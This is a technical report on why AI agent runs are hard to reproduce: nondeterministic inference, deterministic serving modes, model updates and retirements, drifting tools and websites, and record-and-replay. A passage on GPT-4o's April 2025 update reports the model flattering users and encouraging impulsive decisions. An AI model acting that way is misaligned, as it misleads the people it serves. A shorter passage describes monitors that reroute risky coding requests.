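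Each of these changed the scores. With vLLM's ordinary settings and Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were bitwise identical in 49 of 90 comparisons between different chunk sizes and in 3 of 14 between cached and fresh text. When the server read back text it had generated, they matched in 53 of 384 comparisons. Most of these mismatches would not have changed the chosen token, since the test required the score of every token in the vocabulary to match bit for bit.

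Investigators of agents routinely do what the reading test describes. Suppose the model wrote a page of reasoning in round 3 and then the refund call. To see how often it would choose 900, an investigator gives the model the recorded reasoning and lets it continue from there. The server now reads in one pass the reasoning it originally generated token by token, so the scores for the next token may differ slightly from those in the original run, even on the same machine with no other customers.

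Speculative decoding can also change the output. A quick method drafts several tokens and the main model checks them together, which should give the same text as ordinary decoding in less time. *Investigating Flaky `test_eagle_dp`*, an engineer's blog post, describes a vLLM test that compares the two and sometimes failed on one type of GPU, even with batch-invariant mode on. In *Recency Is the Wrong Axis*, a parallel decoder and its one-token-at-a-time equivalent produced identical text on only 31 of 40 problems.

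The evidence is weaker for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks. Hydari and Iqbal list load effects in these models as a possible source of variation. Xin and colleagues found that serving software chooses the kernel settings for these sub-networks based on batch size, but all 18 settings gave bitwise identical results on the model they tested, Qwen3-30B-A3B.

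### Software that repeats the arithmetic

*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition a "tractable engineering problem" rather than a fundamental limit, and several working systems support that view. The simplest approach is to add numbers in the same order for every batch size. For attention, this means fixing the size of each group of tokens instead of the number of groups, so that 1,000 tokens always form three groups of 256 and one of 232. This makes the kernel slower because it can no longer adapt to the load.

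SGLang and vLLM both offer such a mode. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) says that SGLang also splits long prompts only at fixed boundaries and ties each random draw to a seed, so that the same request gives the same output even above temperature zero. In tests of 50 trials, ordinary settings produced as many as 18 different outputs, while the deterministic mode produced only one in each test. The mode originally excluded mixture-of-experts models, but SGLang's *Deterministic Inference* now includes an example with one.

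vLLM's *Batch Invariance* still describes its mode as a beta version. Support has widened, however. vLLM originally required Nvidia's H- or B-series GPUs and now also supports older Nvidia chips and some from AMD and Intel. The tested models include DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS 120B, so a company can run fairly large models this way.

LLM-42, a system from Gond and colleagues at Microsoft Research, keeps the fast kernels and checks their output. The server generates a run of tokens as usual, then recomputes them together in a block of fixed size, so the additions always happen in the same order. It releases the tokens that match. At the first mismatch, it substitutes the recomputed token, discards everything after it and continues from there. It also replaces the stored intermediate results, since small errors in them could affect later tokens. More than half of requests passed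 every check.

Customers of such a server could ask for determinism for individual requests. In a test with eleven simultaneous requests, one of which needed a repeatable answer, SGLang's deterministic mode slowed all eleven and cut total output by 56 percent, while LLM-42 cut it by 2 percent.

Many fast kernels are already batch-invariant, and results vary because the server switches between them. Detent, from Xin and colleagues, finds the few settings that depend on the batch and fixes them before the server starts, choosing the fastest values for the expected traffic. An operator who wanted to repeat a run later would have to keep those values, because a server tuned for other traffic might add numbers in a different order.

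| System | Cost compared with ordinary serving | Source and test |
|---|---|---|
| First batch-invariant kernels in vLLM | 62% more time | Thinking Machines Lab, 8-billion-parameter model |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 34% more time on average | LMSYS, 8-billion-parameter model |
| SGLang's deterministic mode | 1.59 to 6.34 times as long per token | Xin and colleagues, larger models on four GPUs |
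| vLLM's batch-invariant mode | 2.83 to 10.3 times as long per token | Xin and colleagues, larger models on four GPUs |
| LLM-42 | 2% less output with one deterministic request in eleven | Gond and colleagues, 8-billion-parameter model |
| Detent | 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token | Xin and colleagues, larger models on four GPUs |

The performance overhead of repeatability seems to have fallen a long way in a little over a year, although each new system's developers measured its advantage themselves, and the tests used different models and traffic. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, also describes batch-invariant kernels throughout training and use, with "minimal performance overhead".

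None of the systems in the table guarantees the same result on a different type of GPU. Cooper and colleagues built ReproFuse to do this. It replaces the kernels that multiply by the model's weights, which account for most of the calculation. The new kernels add numbers in an order that depends only on the dimensions of the matrices. They also avoid the GPU's specialised matrix circuits, whose internal rounding differs between generations, and use basic instructions that follow a published standard for arithmetic.

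These multiplications gave bitwise identical results on three generations of Nvidia GPU in all seven test cases. LayerCast, which relies on Nvidia's own kernels, did not match across all three generations in any of the seven cases. In complete runs on twelve combinations of model and benchmark, ReproFuse's text differed between GPUs on only one problem. Cooper and colleagues traced the difference to the attention kernel, which ReproFuse does not replace. ReproFuse ran 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

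### Whether the deterministic modes keep their promise

Qin and colleagues ran the same tests on the production modes as on the ordinary ones. They call inference deterministic if, for a fixed model and set-up, requests with the same prompt and random seed always get bitwise identical scores at each position. On Llama-3.1-8B, vLLM's mode passed every comparison. SGLang's mode passed with one attention kernel, but with another it matched in only 3 of the 384 comparisons between read and generated text.

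On Google's Gemma 3 4B, both modes failed some comparisons in every category. In one configuration of vLLM's mode, the scores matched in 193 of 296 comparisons between batches and in none of the 90 between chunk sizes. vLLM's list of tested models includes Gemma 2 but not Gemma 3, so these failures do not contradict its documentation. But an operator who turned the mode on for an untested model could easily assume it worked.

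Qin and colleagues' own system, Vosti, has computer-checked proofs that neither request scheduling nor cache layout can change the scores, provided that trusted parts such as the compiler work correctly. It passed all 5,488 comparisons on seven models. Vosti generated text faster than vLLM's batch-invariant mode but more slowly than SGLang's deterministic mode. The proofs cover only whether results repeat, so a deterministic server could still repeat a wrong calculation.

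### What hosted services offer

Customers of the large commercial services do not seem to have access to any of this. *The deterministic seed your provider treated as a hint not a contract* (2026), an engineer's blog post from June, claims that no major provider has built batch invariance into its general-purpose service. A personal blog is weak evidence for such a broad claim, but it fits how cautiously OpenAI and Anthropic describe repeatability. DeepSeek has the necessary kernels, but in its report it presents them as useful for debugging and training and does not promise customers identical results.

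Cohere's promise of the same tokens for the same seed comes closest to a bitwise guarantee, but it covers only the text, not the numbers the model computes to produce it. The same text would be enough for many investigations.

### Who could repeat a model call exactly

A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can repeat a call exactly if it has prepared for this. Besides the weights, the exact input, the decoding settings and the generator state, it would need:

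- the same serving software, kernels, number format and tuned settings
- the same type and number of GPUs, unless every kernel is known to give identical results on others
- a deterministic mode that works for that model and was already on during the original run

The exact input is easy to get wrong. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date into each prompt. When their tests ran past midnight, up to 37.6 percent of prompts gave different results on different GPUs because the date had changed, not because of the hardware. A record of only the customer's message would not have included the date.

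The deterministic mode also has to be on during the original run. If the shop's server was using ordinary settings when the agent refunded 900 dollars, turning the mode on afterwards makes new runs repeatable, but they may differ from the original. In principle, the shop could still reconstruct the original arithmetic if it had logged how the server grouped its work at every step. Gond and colleagues found that most kernels give a request the same result whenever the total size of the batch is the same, whatever the other requests contain, so the shop might be able to fill the batch with dummy text instead of storing other customers' messages. It would also have to reproduce the state of the cache and how the server split each prompt.

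A provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic has the weights and controls the servers, so it could keep these records or run a deterministic service for selected customers. Customers have neither the weights nor control of the servers, so a shop that uses a hosted model and saves every input and output may still be unable to repeat the calculation that produced the 900.

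## Models that change or disappear behind the same name

An investigator who wants to run the refund agent again can usually request the same model only by name, and the company that hosts the model decides what handles requests for that name. If the shop sends the same input a month later, new software or even a different model may process it. Chen, Zaharia and Zou documented such drift early, in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023).

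### What a model name covers

A model name refers mainly to a set of weights, but other parts of the service also affect the answer. The company may add a system prompt, which gives the model standing instructions that the customer does not see, and may run filters that check requests or answers for dangerous content. A router chooses which server handles each request, and sometimes which model. The serving software then runs the weights at a certain numerical precision on a certain type of chip. Hydari and Iqbal list routing, precision and model version among the things that a seed usually cannot keep constant in a managed service.

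Anthropic runs its Claude models on Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. *A postmortem of three recent issues* gives the company's aim as the "same quality responses" on all of them. That is a weaker goal than producing the same text. A change of chip alone can alter the arithmetic, and therefore the text.

### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is a fixed version of a model, often with a date in its name, such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. An alias is a name that the company can point to different versions over time. Google pointed the alias `gemini-flash-latest` to Gemini 3 Flash Preview in January 2026 and to Gemini 3.5 Flash in May. If a record names the model only by this alias, a reader needs the date of the run and the dates of Google's switches to identify the version.

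The format of a model name does not show whether the name can later refer to a different model. The undated `claude-opus-4-5` refers to a single dated snapshot, and newer Anthropic names such as `claude-opus-4-6` have no date.

A snapshot normally fixes the weights, but the provider can still change its servers, filters and interface. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the October 2026 version of its interface rejects temperature, top-p and top-k for every model. A customer who moves to that version can no longer set the temperature on Claude Sonnet 4.6, although the model is the same.

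Google has also routed requests for one specific model to another. In July 2026 it advised most developers to use the names of specific "stable" models, which "usually don't change", and gave `gemini-3.5-flash` as its example. On 8 October it began routing requests for that name to Gemini 3.6 Flash, and requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash, which was eight weeks old, to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google's release notes first mentioned both changes that day. An agent that requested `gemini-3.7-flash` on 7 October and 9 October would have used two different models.

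### Changes under an unchanged name

OpenAI changed GPT-4o several times within a week in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), an update rolled out in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April made the model flatter users and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly with a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the other tests looked good.

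By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew that the updated GPT-4o was flattering users. It changed the system prompt that night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In less than a week, "GPT-4o" had therefore meant the earlier version, the update, and the update with a new system prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two users could have had different versions at the same time. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. A saved chat would show the flattery and the name GPT-4o, but not which version wrote the replies.

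Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025 are more relevant to agents because they affected customers who had asked for a particular model. From 5 August, a routing error sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. The error affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests at first, and 16 percent in the worst hour on 31 August, after Anthropic made a routine change to how it distributed traffic. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

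Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so after one request went to the wrong server, the same user's next request was likely to go there too. An agent sends many requests in one run, so this fault could have affected most of one run and none of the next.

On 25 August Anthropic introduced a separate fault that sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer. Around then, new code for choosing tokens exposed a fault in the software that prepares programs for Google's chips. The server's quick approximation for finding the most probable tokens could drop the most probable one for some batch sizes. In the refund example, this fault would have removed "90" from the possible choices and made the overpayment almost certain, even though the model had scored both amounts correctly.

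Anthropic had found a related fault in December 2024 that occasionally dropped the most probable token at temperature zero, a setting at which the model should always choose that token. The 2025 fault was hard to reproduce because it appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish their reports from the usual complaints. It opened an investigation late in the month and began to roll out a fix for the routing error on 4 September, 30 days after the error began. The fix had reached all of Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September. Anthropic published its technical explanation on 17 September, according to its incident log for customers, *Model output quality* (2025). A customer who had saved every output could have found the stray Thai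 characters, but would have had much more trouble spotting the misrouted requests, because they used the same model name as all the others and the answers were merely worse.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints in spring 2026 to three harness changes in Claude Code and related products, while the model service stayed the same.

| Change to Claude Code | Dates in 2026 | Where it would appear in a full log of requests |
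|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | The effort setting |
| Older reasoning deleted on every turn after an hour's idleness, because of a bug | 26 March to 10 April | The instruction to clear reasoning |
| New instruction to keep answers short | 16 to 20 April | The system prompt |

Anthropic announced the lower effort setting in the product, but took more than a week to find the cause of the deleted reasoning. That bug would mislead an investigator who had only the visible conversation, because the model would seem to have ignored its earlier reasoning when in fact the harness had stopped sending it.

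Users could also find evidence of a switch that OpenAI made deliberately. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that automated monitors look for signs of cyberattacks in requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and send risky ones to the less capable GPT-5.2. The forum post *Ask HN* (2026) describes a customer who had selected GPT-5.3-Codex and noticed on 12 February 2026 that it had become slower and felt different. The customer switched on detailed logging and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` in the response's model field. A harness that stored only the requested name would have recorded the wrong model. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that ordinary development work often triggers the monitors and that repeated flags can lead OpenAI to reroute all of a customer's requests.

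### Retirement

Companies also withdraw models, usually within a year or two of release. OpenAI promises six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, unless safety or legal compliance requires faster withdrawal. It may retire preview models with about two weeks' notice. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Google promises two weeks for previews, but its notice for stable models has varied widely.

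| Model | Announcement | End of access | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 11 June 2026 | 11 December 2026 | 6 months |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 October 2026 | 14 January 2027 | 3 months |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 September 2026 | 30 November 2026 | 61 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 23 November 2026 | 22 January 2027 | 60 days |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2 November 2026 | 1 December 2026 | 29 days |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1 December 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 14 days |

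OpenAI gives no reason for the shorter notice on GPT-4.1. It retires aliases and snapshots together, so a customer who pinned `gpt-5-2025-08-07` loses access on the same day as one who uses `gpt-5`. In some cases, customers may be able to keep using a model by paying for dedicated capacity.

The Gemini dates come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which collects Google's announcements. In September, Google assured existing users of its 2.5 models that it would serve them "until further notice". Six weeks later, it gave that notice for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

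A request for a retired Claude model fails with an error. Google had a similar rule in December 2025, when its *Gemini deprecations* described a shut-down model as "completely turned off". Google now often sends the request to a newer model instead. Since 1 December 2026, requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro have gone to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Rerouting keeps a customer's product working, but an error is more useful to an investigator because it makes clear that the model is gone. Without one, the investigator might take the newer model's plausible answer as evidence about the original.

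The two Google services also differ in how they handle retired models. On Google Cloud, a request for a retired model typically fails, according to Google. Amazon and Google set their own retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so an investigator may still find a model there after Anthropic has withdrawn it.

Outsiders can lose the chance to test a model even earlier. Google Cloud blocks new users from a model one month before retiring it. In September 2026, Google limited its 2.5 models to people who had already used them. An independent expert the shop hired after that date might have been unable to run a model the shop was still using.

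### Preserved weights and sudden withdrawals

Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights for the long term and hopes to make past models available again someday. It acknowledges that retiring models takes away ones that researchers need for ongoing and comparative studies. Anthropic could load the weights of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to study a run from last summer, but the shop whose agent made that run has had no access to the model through Anthropic since 30 November.

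Even Anthropic would need more than the weights to repeat a run exactly. To reproduce the dropped tokens of 2025, for example, it would also need the version of the sampling code in use at the time.

Access can also end without notice. On Friday 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. That night Anthropic disabled both models for everyone (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). ABC News' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026) ties the ban to cybersecurity concerns. Customers regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*.

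Anthropic's 60 days' notice applies to planned retirements, so it did not protect customers here. A business whose Fable 5 agent failed on 11 June could not have run it again for almost three weeks. Even a customer that had planned around the published retirement dates would have had no chance to collect outputs from the model before it went offline.

### Testing whether a model has changed

The simplest check is to compare the model name in the request with the one in the response, which was enough to reveal the switch to GPT-5.2. OpenAI's older Chat Completions interface can also return a "system fingerprint", a code for the configuration of the servers behind the model. If the code differs between two runs, something in that configuration has changed, but the code does not identify what. A matching code is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because OpenAI decides which changes produce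 a new code.

Outsiders can also test the model's behaviour. The shop saves a complete input from just before the model chooses an amount, sends it many times while the model is known to be working normally, and counts the overpayments. Later it sends the same input equally often and counts again. If the shares of overpayments are p₁ and p₂, their average is p̄ and each sample contains n answers, a standard test calculates

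z = (p₂ − p₁) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄) / n)

The denominator is roughly how much the two shares typically differ by chance when the model has not changed. If z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, the shop concludes that the model has changed. Suppose the model overpaid in 20 of 200 answers (10 percent) in January and 36 of 200 (18 percent) in June. Then z is about 2.3, so the shop would conclude that it has changed.

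This test has two error rates. With a threshold of 1.96, it raises a false alarm about 5 percent of the time when nothing has changed. How often it misses a real change depends on the size of the change and the number of answers. If the true rate of overpayment rises from 10 to 20 percent, the approximate figures are:

| Answers in each sample | Chance of detecting the change | Chance of missing it |
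|---|---|---|
| 50 | 29% | 71% |
| 100 | 51% | 49% |
| 200 | 80% | 20% |
| 400 | 98% | 2% |

Frequent testing produces more false alarms. If the shop ran a test every week with new samples each time, it would have a 93 percent chance of at least one false alarm in a year. A threshold of 3.29 would cut that to about 5 percent, but each sample would need about 430 answers to keep the 80 percent chance of detecting the change.

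This test can hardly detect small shifts. If rounding moved the rate of overpayment from 10 to 10.5 percent, the shop would need nearly 58,000 answers in each sample for an 80 percent chance of noticing. Ordinary changes in server load are therefore unlikely to cause false alarms, but the test would also have missed the early weeks of Anthropic's routing error. Misrouting 0.8 percent of requests would have raised the rate only from 10 to 10.7 percent, even if every misrouted request had led to an overpayment.

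The calculation assumes that the answers are independent, but sticky routing could send a whole batch of test requests to one faulty server, so the shop should spread its requests over separate sessions and times of day. It should also send the saved input directly to the model, because a test through a product such as Claude Code would pick up changes in the harness as well.

A positive result shows that the answers have changed, but the cause could be new weights, a new system prompt or a server fault. A negative result applies only to the inputs tested, so the model could handle refunds as before but complaints differently. Most importantly, the shop needs a sample from before the change, because answers collected only after the 900-dollar refund can show whether the model changes from then on, but not whether it had already changed.

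### Weights that anyone can keep

The shop can download an open-weight model's weights and keep them indefinitely. It can also calculate a checksum, a short code that almost certainly changes if anyone alters the file, and store it with each run. No company can then retire the model, switch it for another or add a hidden instruction. The shop also has to keep the serving software and the input template.

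These advantages depend on the shop running the model itself. If it pays another company to host the same open weights, that company can lower the precision or change the software without telling anyone. The shop does have a better test in this case, since it can run its own copy of the weights at any time and compare the answers with the hosted service's, even if it saved no sample beforehand.

The difference between open and closed weights soon mattered for Khatchadourian's measurements of financial agents. Two of the five models in the faulty-data comparison, Qwen 2.5 7B and GPT-OSS 20B, have open weights, so anyone can still download them and run the cases again. Of the three closed models, Google shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, and Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 two weeks later.

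## Tools, websites and files that have changed since the run

A team that kept its own copy of the model and repeated the arithmetic exactly could still get a different run, because the tools may return different results. Hydari and Iqbal point out that a seed cannot stop a webpage or database row from changing, or prevent a timeout.

### Why the same call returns something else

Often somebody has edited the content. The shop's order database changes through ordinary business, as the warehouse marks a replacement as sent, the customer cancels, or a colleague adds a note. Other people and agents can also make such changes during a run, after the agent has looked up the order but before it pays.

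Search results change over time because the search company adjusts its rankings and new pages keep appearing. Many websites also tailor pages to the visitor's location, language or earlier visits. Matching the browser settings does not guarantee the same page. *Software Testing at the Network Layer* (2026) cites a 2023 study that visited 1.7 million pages with five browser set-ups and found different results even between identical set-ups.

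Some results depend on the current time, so they can change even when nobody has touched the data. A search for "orders from the last 30 days" finds the chairs in the week they arrive, but not five weeks later.

Other differences come from temporary failures. *WAREX* (2025) tests how web agents cope with network errors, server errors and scripts that fail to load, all of which may be gone an hour later. Re-running an agent can also cause new failures, because many services limit how many requests a customer may send in a given period. In an early test, *DynamicMCPBench* (Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues, 2026) lost nine of ten recorded Wikipedia runs because its own requests exceeded the limit. *Back to Basics* (2026), a study of web agents, found that websites challenged its browser more often as it sent more requests from one address, so the study left two minutes between runs on the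 same site.

### How often tool results change

Kamiński and colleagues also measured the change directly by resending the recorded tool calls from 246 runs to the live services. The tools in these runs used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. No model took part, so the model could not have caused any of the differences.

Of the 938 calls that completed, 33 percent returned the same result as before. Another 67 percent worked but returned something different, and only 0.4 percent failed because the interface had changed or the data had disappeared. The rates varied widely by subject:

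| Type of service | Completed calls | Same result as before |
|---|---|---|
| Developer tools | 29 | 90% |
| Finance and markets | 74 | 58% |
| AI and agent tools | 115 | 36% |
| Law and compliance | 432 | 26% |
| Government statistics | 61 | 25% |
| Science and health | 47 | 19% |

The overall figure is a poor guide to any particular service. Legal services made up 46 percent of the calls, and most of those went to one publisher's group of national law databases. Some of these databases returned the same result every time, and others almost never did. A further 320 calls failed for unknown reasons. If all of those failures were permanent, the share of broken calls would be 26 percent rather than 0.4 percent. The measurement also does not separate changes that would affect an agent's decision from harmless ones.

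Even so, investigators could easily miss these changes, because most of these services returned a normal-looking answer with different contents instead of an error message that would reveal the change.

The shop could use the same method before it re-runs the refund agent. It would resend the recorded order lookup and page request, without the model, and compare the results with the record. If both match and the agent still behaves differently, the shop can look for the cause in the model, its servers or the harness.

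### Benchmarks that stopped working

Benchmarks show changes over longer periods, because researchers return to the same tasks months or years later. ToolBench, from 2023, tests models on thousands of APIs, the interfaces through which programs use online services. *StableToolBench* (Guo, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 44.4 percent of calls succeeded when those APIs were tried again.

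Mind2Web, also from 2023, collected tasks on 137 websites. *WebCanvas* (2024) re-checked 780 of the tasks, leaving out those that mentioned particular dates or times, and found that 96 (12 percent) had expired. In *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025), Xue, Qi and colleagues sampled 650 tasks and found that 47 percent were invalid or had outdated reference steps. That 47 percent includes tasks that an agent could still complete by a new route, so the two figures do not give a rate of decay.

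Researchers have repaired WebVoyager, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, in several incompatible ways. *Back to Basics* kept 536 tasks. It dropped 48 that earlier teams had treated as impossible, 43 on a dictionary site that blocked its browser, and 16 with outdated wording. It also moved the dates in 64 travel tasks forward by three years. *RMSWeb* (2026) dropped 55 tasks as outdated and kept 588.

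*Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) criticises such choices as often subjective. It reports that Browser Use, which makes a web agent, excluded 55 tasks as "impossible" when many were only difficult. Skyvern, another developer, changed a request for a five-star recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find. These decisions affect scores considerably. In *Back to Basics*, one agent solved 60.3 percent of the full set of tasks and 69.2 percent of the reduced set.

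An outdated benchmark can also count correct answers as wrong. *WebFovea* (2026) examined 100 tasks on live websites. In 13 of them, the reference answer was out of date or used a different definition from the site's. Another 16 sites were unreachable from the researchers' network. Anyone who saw only the scores could have mistaken either problem for an error by the agent.

### Tools that write

The refund agent's order lookup and page request only read data, so repeating them is usually harmless. The refund tool changes data, and so does the tool that passes a case to a human, because it creates work for somebody. Requests that appear only to read data can also change something. Opening a message may mark it as read, for example, and any request may count towards a daily limit.

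Once the payment service has sent the 900 dollars, a second run starts with the refund already made. If the order record shows the refund, the agent may see it and decline to issue another. An investigator could mistake that for evidence that the agent normally handles such cases well. If the record does not show the refund, the agent may pay again.

Payment services commonly prevent duplicates by giving each request a unique reference and ignoring any later request that reuses it. This works when an ordinary program resends an identical request, but an agent may write a new request with a new reference. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated bank in *ACRFence*. They let an agent complete a transfer, then restored it to a saved point just before the payment. All ten restored agents paid a second time, while none of the ten agents that were not restored did. The test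 was small and used one model, but any bank that identifies duplicates only by their reference would have the same problem.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state does not undo changes to the tools, websites and files it used. The "rewind" feature in ADK, Google's kit for building agents, does not manage external systems, and Google's documentation leaves developers to restore those themselves. Zheng and colleagues examined 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensured a tool call would take effect exactly once. Researchers have paid little attention to the problem. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found a rollback mechanism in only 27 of 435 works.

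Reversing the refund by hand would not recreate the original situation, because the order would show both a refund and a reversal, and the customer would already have the confirmation message.

### Inputs that a record often misses

Some of the changes happen inside the shop's own systems, where a record of messages and tool names may not reveal them.

| Input | How it could change the refund run |
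|---|---|
| File contents at the moment of reading | The record gives the name of the policy file, but someone has edited the file since |
| Memory from earlier conversations | The agent had a note that this customer receives full refunds, and the note has expired |
| Retrieved documents | The search tool now selects a different paragraph of the policy |
| Tools and permissions | The shop has since barred the agent from paying more than 500 dollars |
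| Time zone | A complaint made late on the last eligible day counts as a day late on a server in another zone |
| Order in which parallel calls returned | The policy now reaches the model before the order record instead of after it |

The last case arises when the harness starts several calls at once and adds each response to the model's input as it arrives. A slower database can then change the order of the responses, even if each one is the same as in the original run.

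Saving the complete model input for each round would preserve the file text, the notes, the retrieved paragraph and the sequence of responses. It might not preserve the permissions, because the input may not show a payment limit until the agent exceeds it. It would also omit everything the agent could have read but didn't. If the agent opened the refund page in the original run but opens the returns page in the re-run, the saved input won't contain the returns page. The shop would need a copy of the website from the time of the original run.

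### Copies of files and databases

A container packages a program with its files and supporting software. A snapshot of the container preserves all the files an agent could have opened in it, but anything the program fetches from outside can still change. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, runs each task in a container. Its developers reviewed the tasks extensively before release, but users reported dozens of defects within months. Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues repaired 28 tasks in *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), 12 of them at least partly because software packages, APIs or web content had changed. They removed outside dependencies where they could and locked the rest to particular versions.

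One of those tasks had become easier to pass because its container no longer built properly. This left the grading program without the correct answer, so it accepted wrong answers. After the repair, the average pass rate fell from 53 to 37 percent.

Buchanan and colleagues detected such changes by running a known correct solution again, which is more reliable than asking a model to inspect the task. In their results, more than half of the failed attempts on the repaired benchmark ran out of time, so a slower machine or model service could turn a success into a failure even in a container that keeps every file unchanged.

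A database copy lets the agent make changes without affecting the real records. *WebArena-Pro* (2026) resets its websites' data before each task. In *Back to Basics*, every browser session reads the same starting data but writes its changes to a private layer. With such a system, the shop could run the refund agent 100 times at once without one run's payments appearing in another.

The copy has to show the database as it was just before the run. If the shop makes the copy only after the refund, it has to reconstruct the earlier state from a backup or a history of changes. It may also have to set the clock back, or an agent working with November's orders in March could conclude that the refund period has ended.

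### Web archives

Web archives store the responses a browser received when it loaded a page. This works well for a plain-text policy page. But many modern pages arrive as a nearly empty frame plus scripts that fetch the content, and those scripts run again when someone opens the archived page.

Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Web Execution Bundles*, tested how faithfully a replayed web archive reproduces the original visit. They recorded about 8,000 popular websites in two standard archive formats, replayed them, and counted how often each site's scripts used certain browser functions. Only 54 percent of the counts matched those from the original visit. Advertisements and checks for automated visitors need a live connection to a server, and scripts may also depend on the time or random numbers. Replaying an old archive in a new browser adds differences because browsers change which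 scripts they allow to run.

These counts measure activity behind the page, so the visible text may have matched more often. Hantke and colleagues' own format, which also records what the browser did with the responses, matched 93 percent of the counts. That makes it a better record of the original visit, but because it covers only that visit, it cannot show what a different click would have produced.

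An archived page can combine material from different days. *Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, 2023) reports almost 15,000 archived copies of CNN's front page from 2015 and 2016 in which the page frame and the news loaded into it were captured more than two days apart. If the shop's policy page also loaded its text separately, an archived copy with the right date could show a policy from another week.

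### Self-hosted sites and services owned by others

Running a complete copy of a website avoids these problems, because the agent can click anywhere and the site's own software responds. WebArena took this approach. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes it as a benchmark of 812 tasks on six self-hosted sites, including a shop and a copy of Wikipedia, each with a fixed starting state.

Fixing the websites left problems with the grading, so a later release, WebArena-Verified, also audited the tasks and reference answers. According to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026), WebArena-Verified keeps its data under version control and replaces the graders with deterministic ones. It also checks recorded network traffic and separates tasks that change data from those that only retrieve information or navigate, according to *Environment Maps* (2026). This version still depends on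 files that somebody has to keep available. *Web$hell* (2026) had to leave out 23 of the 812 tasks because its researchers could not download the Wikipedia copy.

The larger limitation is that few websites can be copied in full. Xue and colleagues note that replicas are hard to build, so such benchmarks cover only a small variety of sites. The refund agent's shop can copy its own website and order database, but it has no access to the software or data of its payment company, a courier or a search engine.

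A re-run can use a test account if the service's owner offers one, but the account may lack the customer's history or have different limits. Guo and colleagues instead served stored responses and had a language model imitate APIs that no longer worked. A follow-up, *StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025), trained models to imitate more than 7,000 APIs.

Researchers who need live websites mostly try to limit the effects of changes to those sites. *RMSWeb* ran all the models it compared within the same period, so that the websites would be roughly the same for each. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) commits its developers to regularly checking 23 web addresses and 20 tasks by hand, and to archiving each earlier version of the benchmark. *WebFovea* recommends storing a dated screenshot with every reference answer. The shop could easily save a screenshot of the refund policy, which would show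 what the page said when the agent read it, but no agent could use it to browse the rest of the site.

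## Playing back a complete recording

Playback takes every model output and tool response from the record, so changed websites and retired models don't affect it, and it doesn't repeat payments. Programmers developed the method for ordinary software, where it can repeat much more of a run than it can for an agent that uses a hosted model.

### Record and replay in ordinary software

A processor given the same instructions and data nearly always produces the same result. Programs vary between runs mainly because their outside inputs differ, such as files, network messages or the time. *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues, 2017) describes rr, a debugger from Mozilla that relies on the processor's consistency. It saves the unpredictable inputs that cross a boundary drawn around a program, then runs the program again on those inputs. If rr has captured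 all of them, the program repeats everything it did inside the boundary.

rr places the boundary between the program and the Linux operating system. A program that needs a file asks the operating system for it through a system call. During recording, the call runs normally and rr saves the data that comes back. During replay, the program runs until it reaches the same call. rr then skips the call and copies the saved data into the program's memory, so the replay works even if somebody has since deleted the file.

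Some unpredictable inputs are harder to notice, such as an instruction that reads the processor's clock, which rr has to intercept. Many programs also run several threads (streams of instructions) at once, and the result can depend on which thread reaches a piece of memory first. rr therefore runs one thread at a time and records when it switches between them. Recording took less than twice the normal running time for four of five test programs, but nearly eight times the normal running time for the fifth, which starts thousands of short processes.

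A small error in the recorder may have no visible effect until much later. O'Callahan and colleagues found such errors very hard to trace, so they added many checks to rr that stop the replay as close to the cause as possible.

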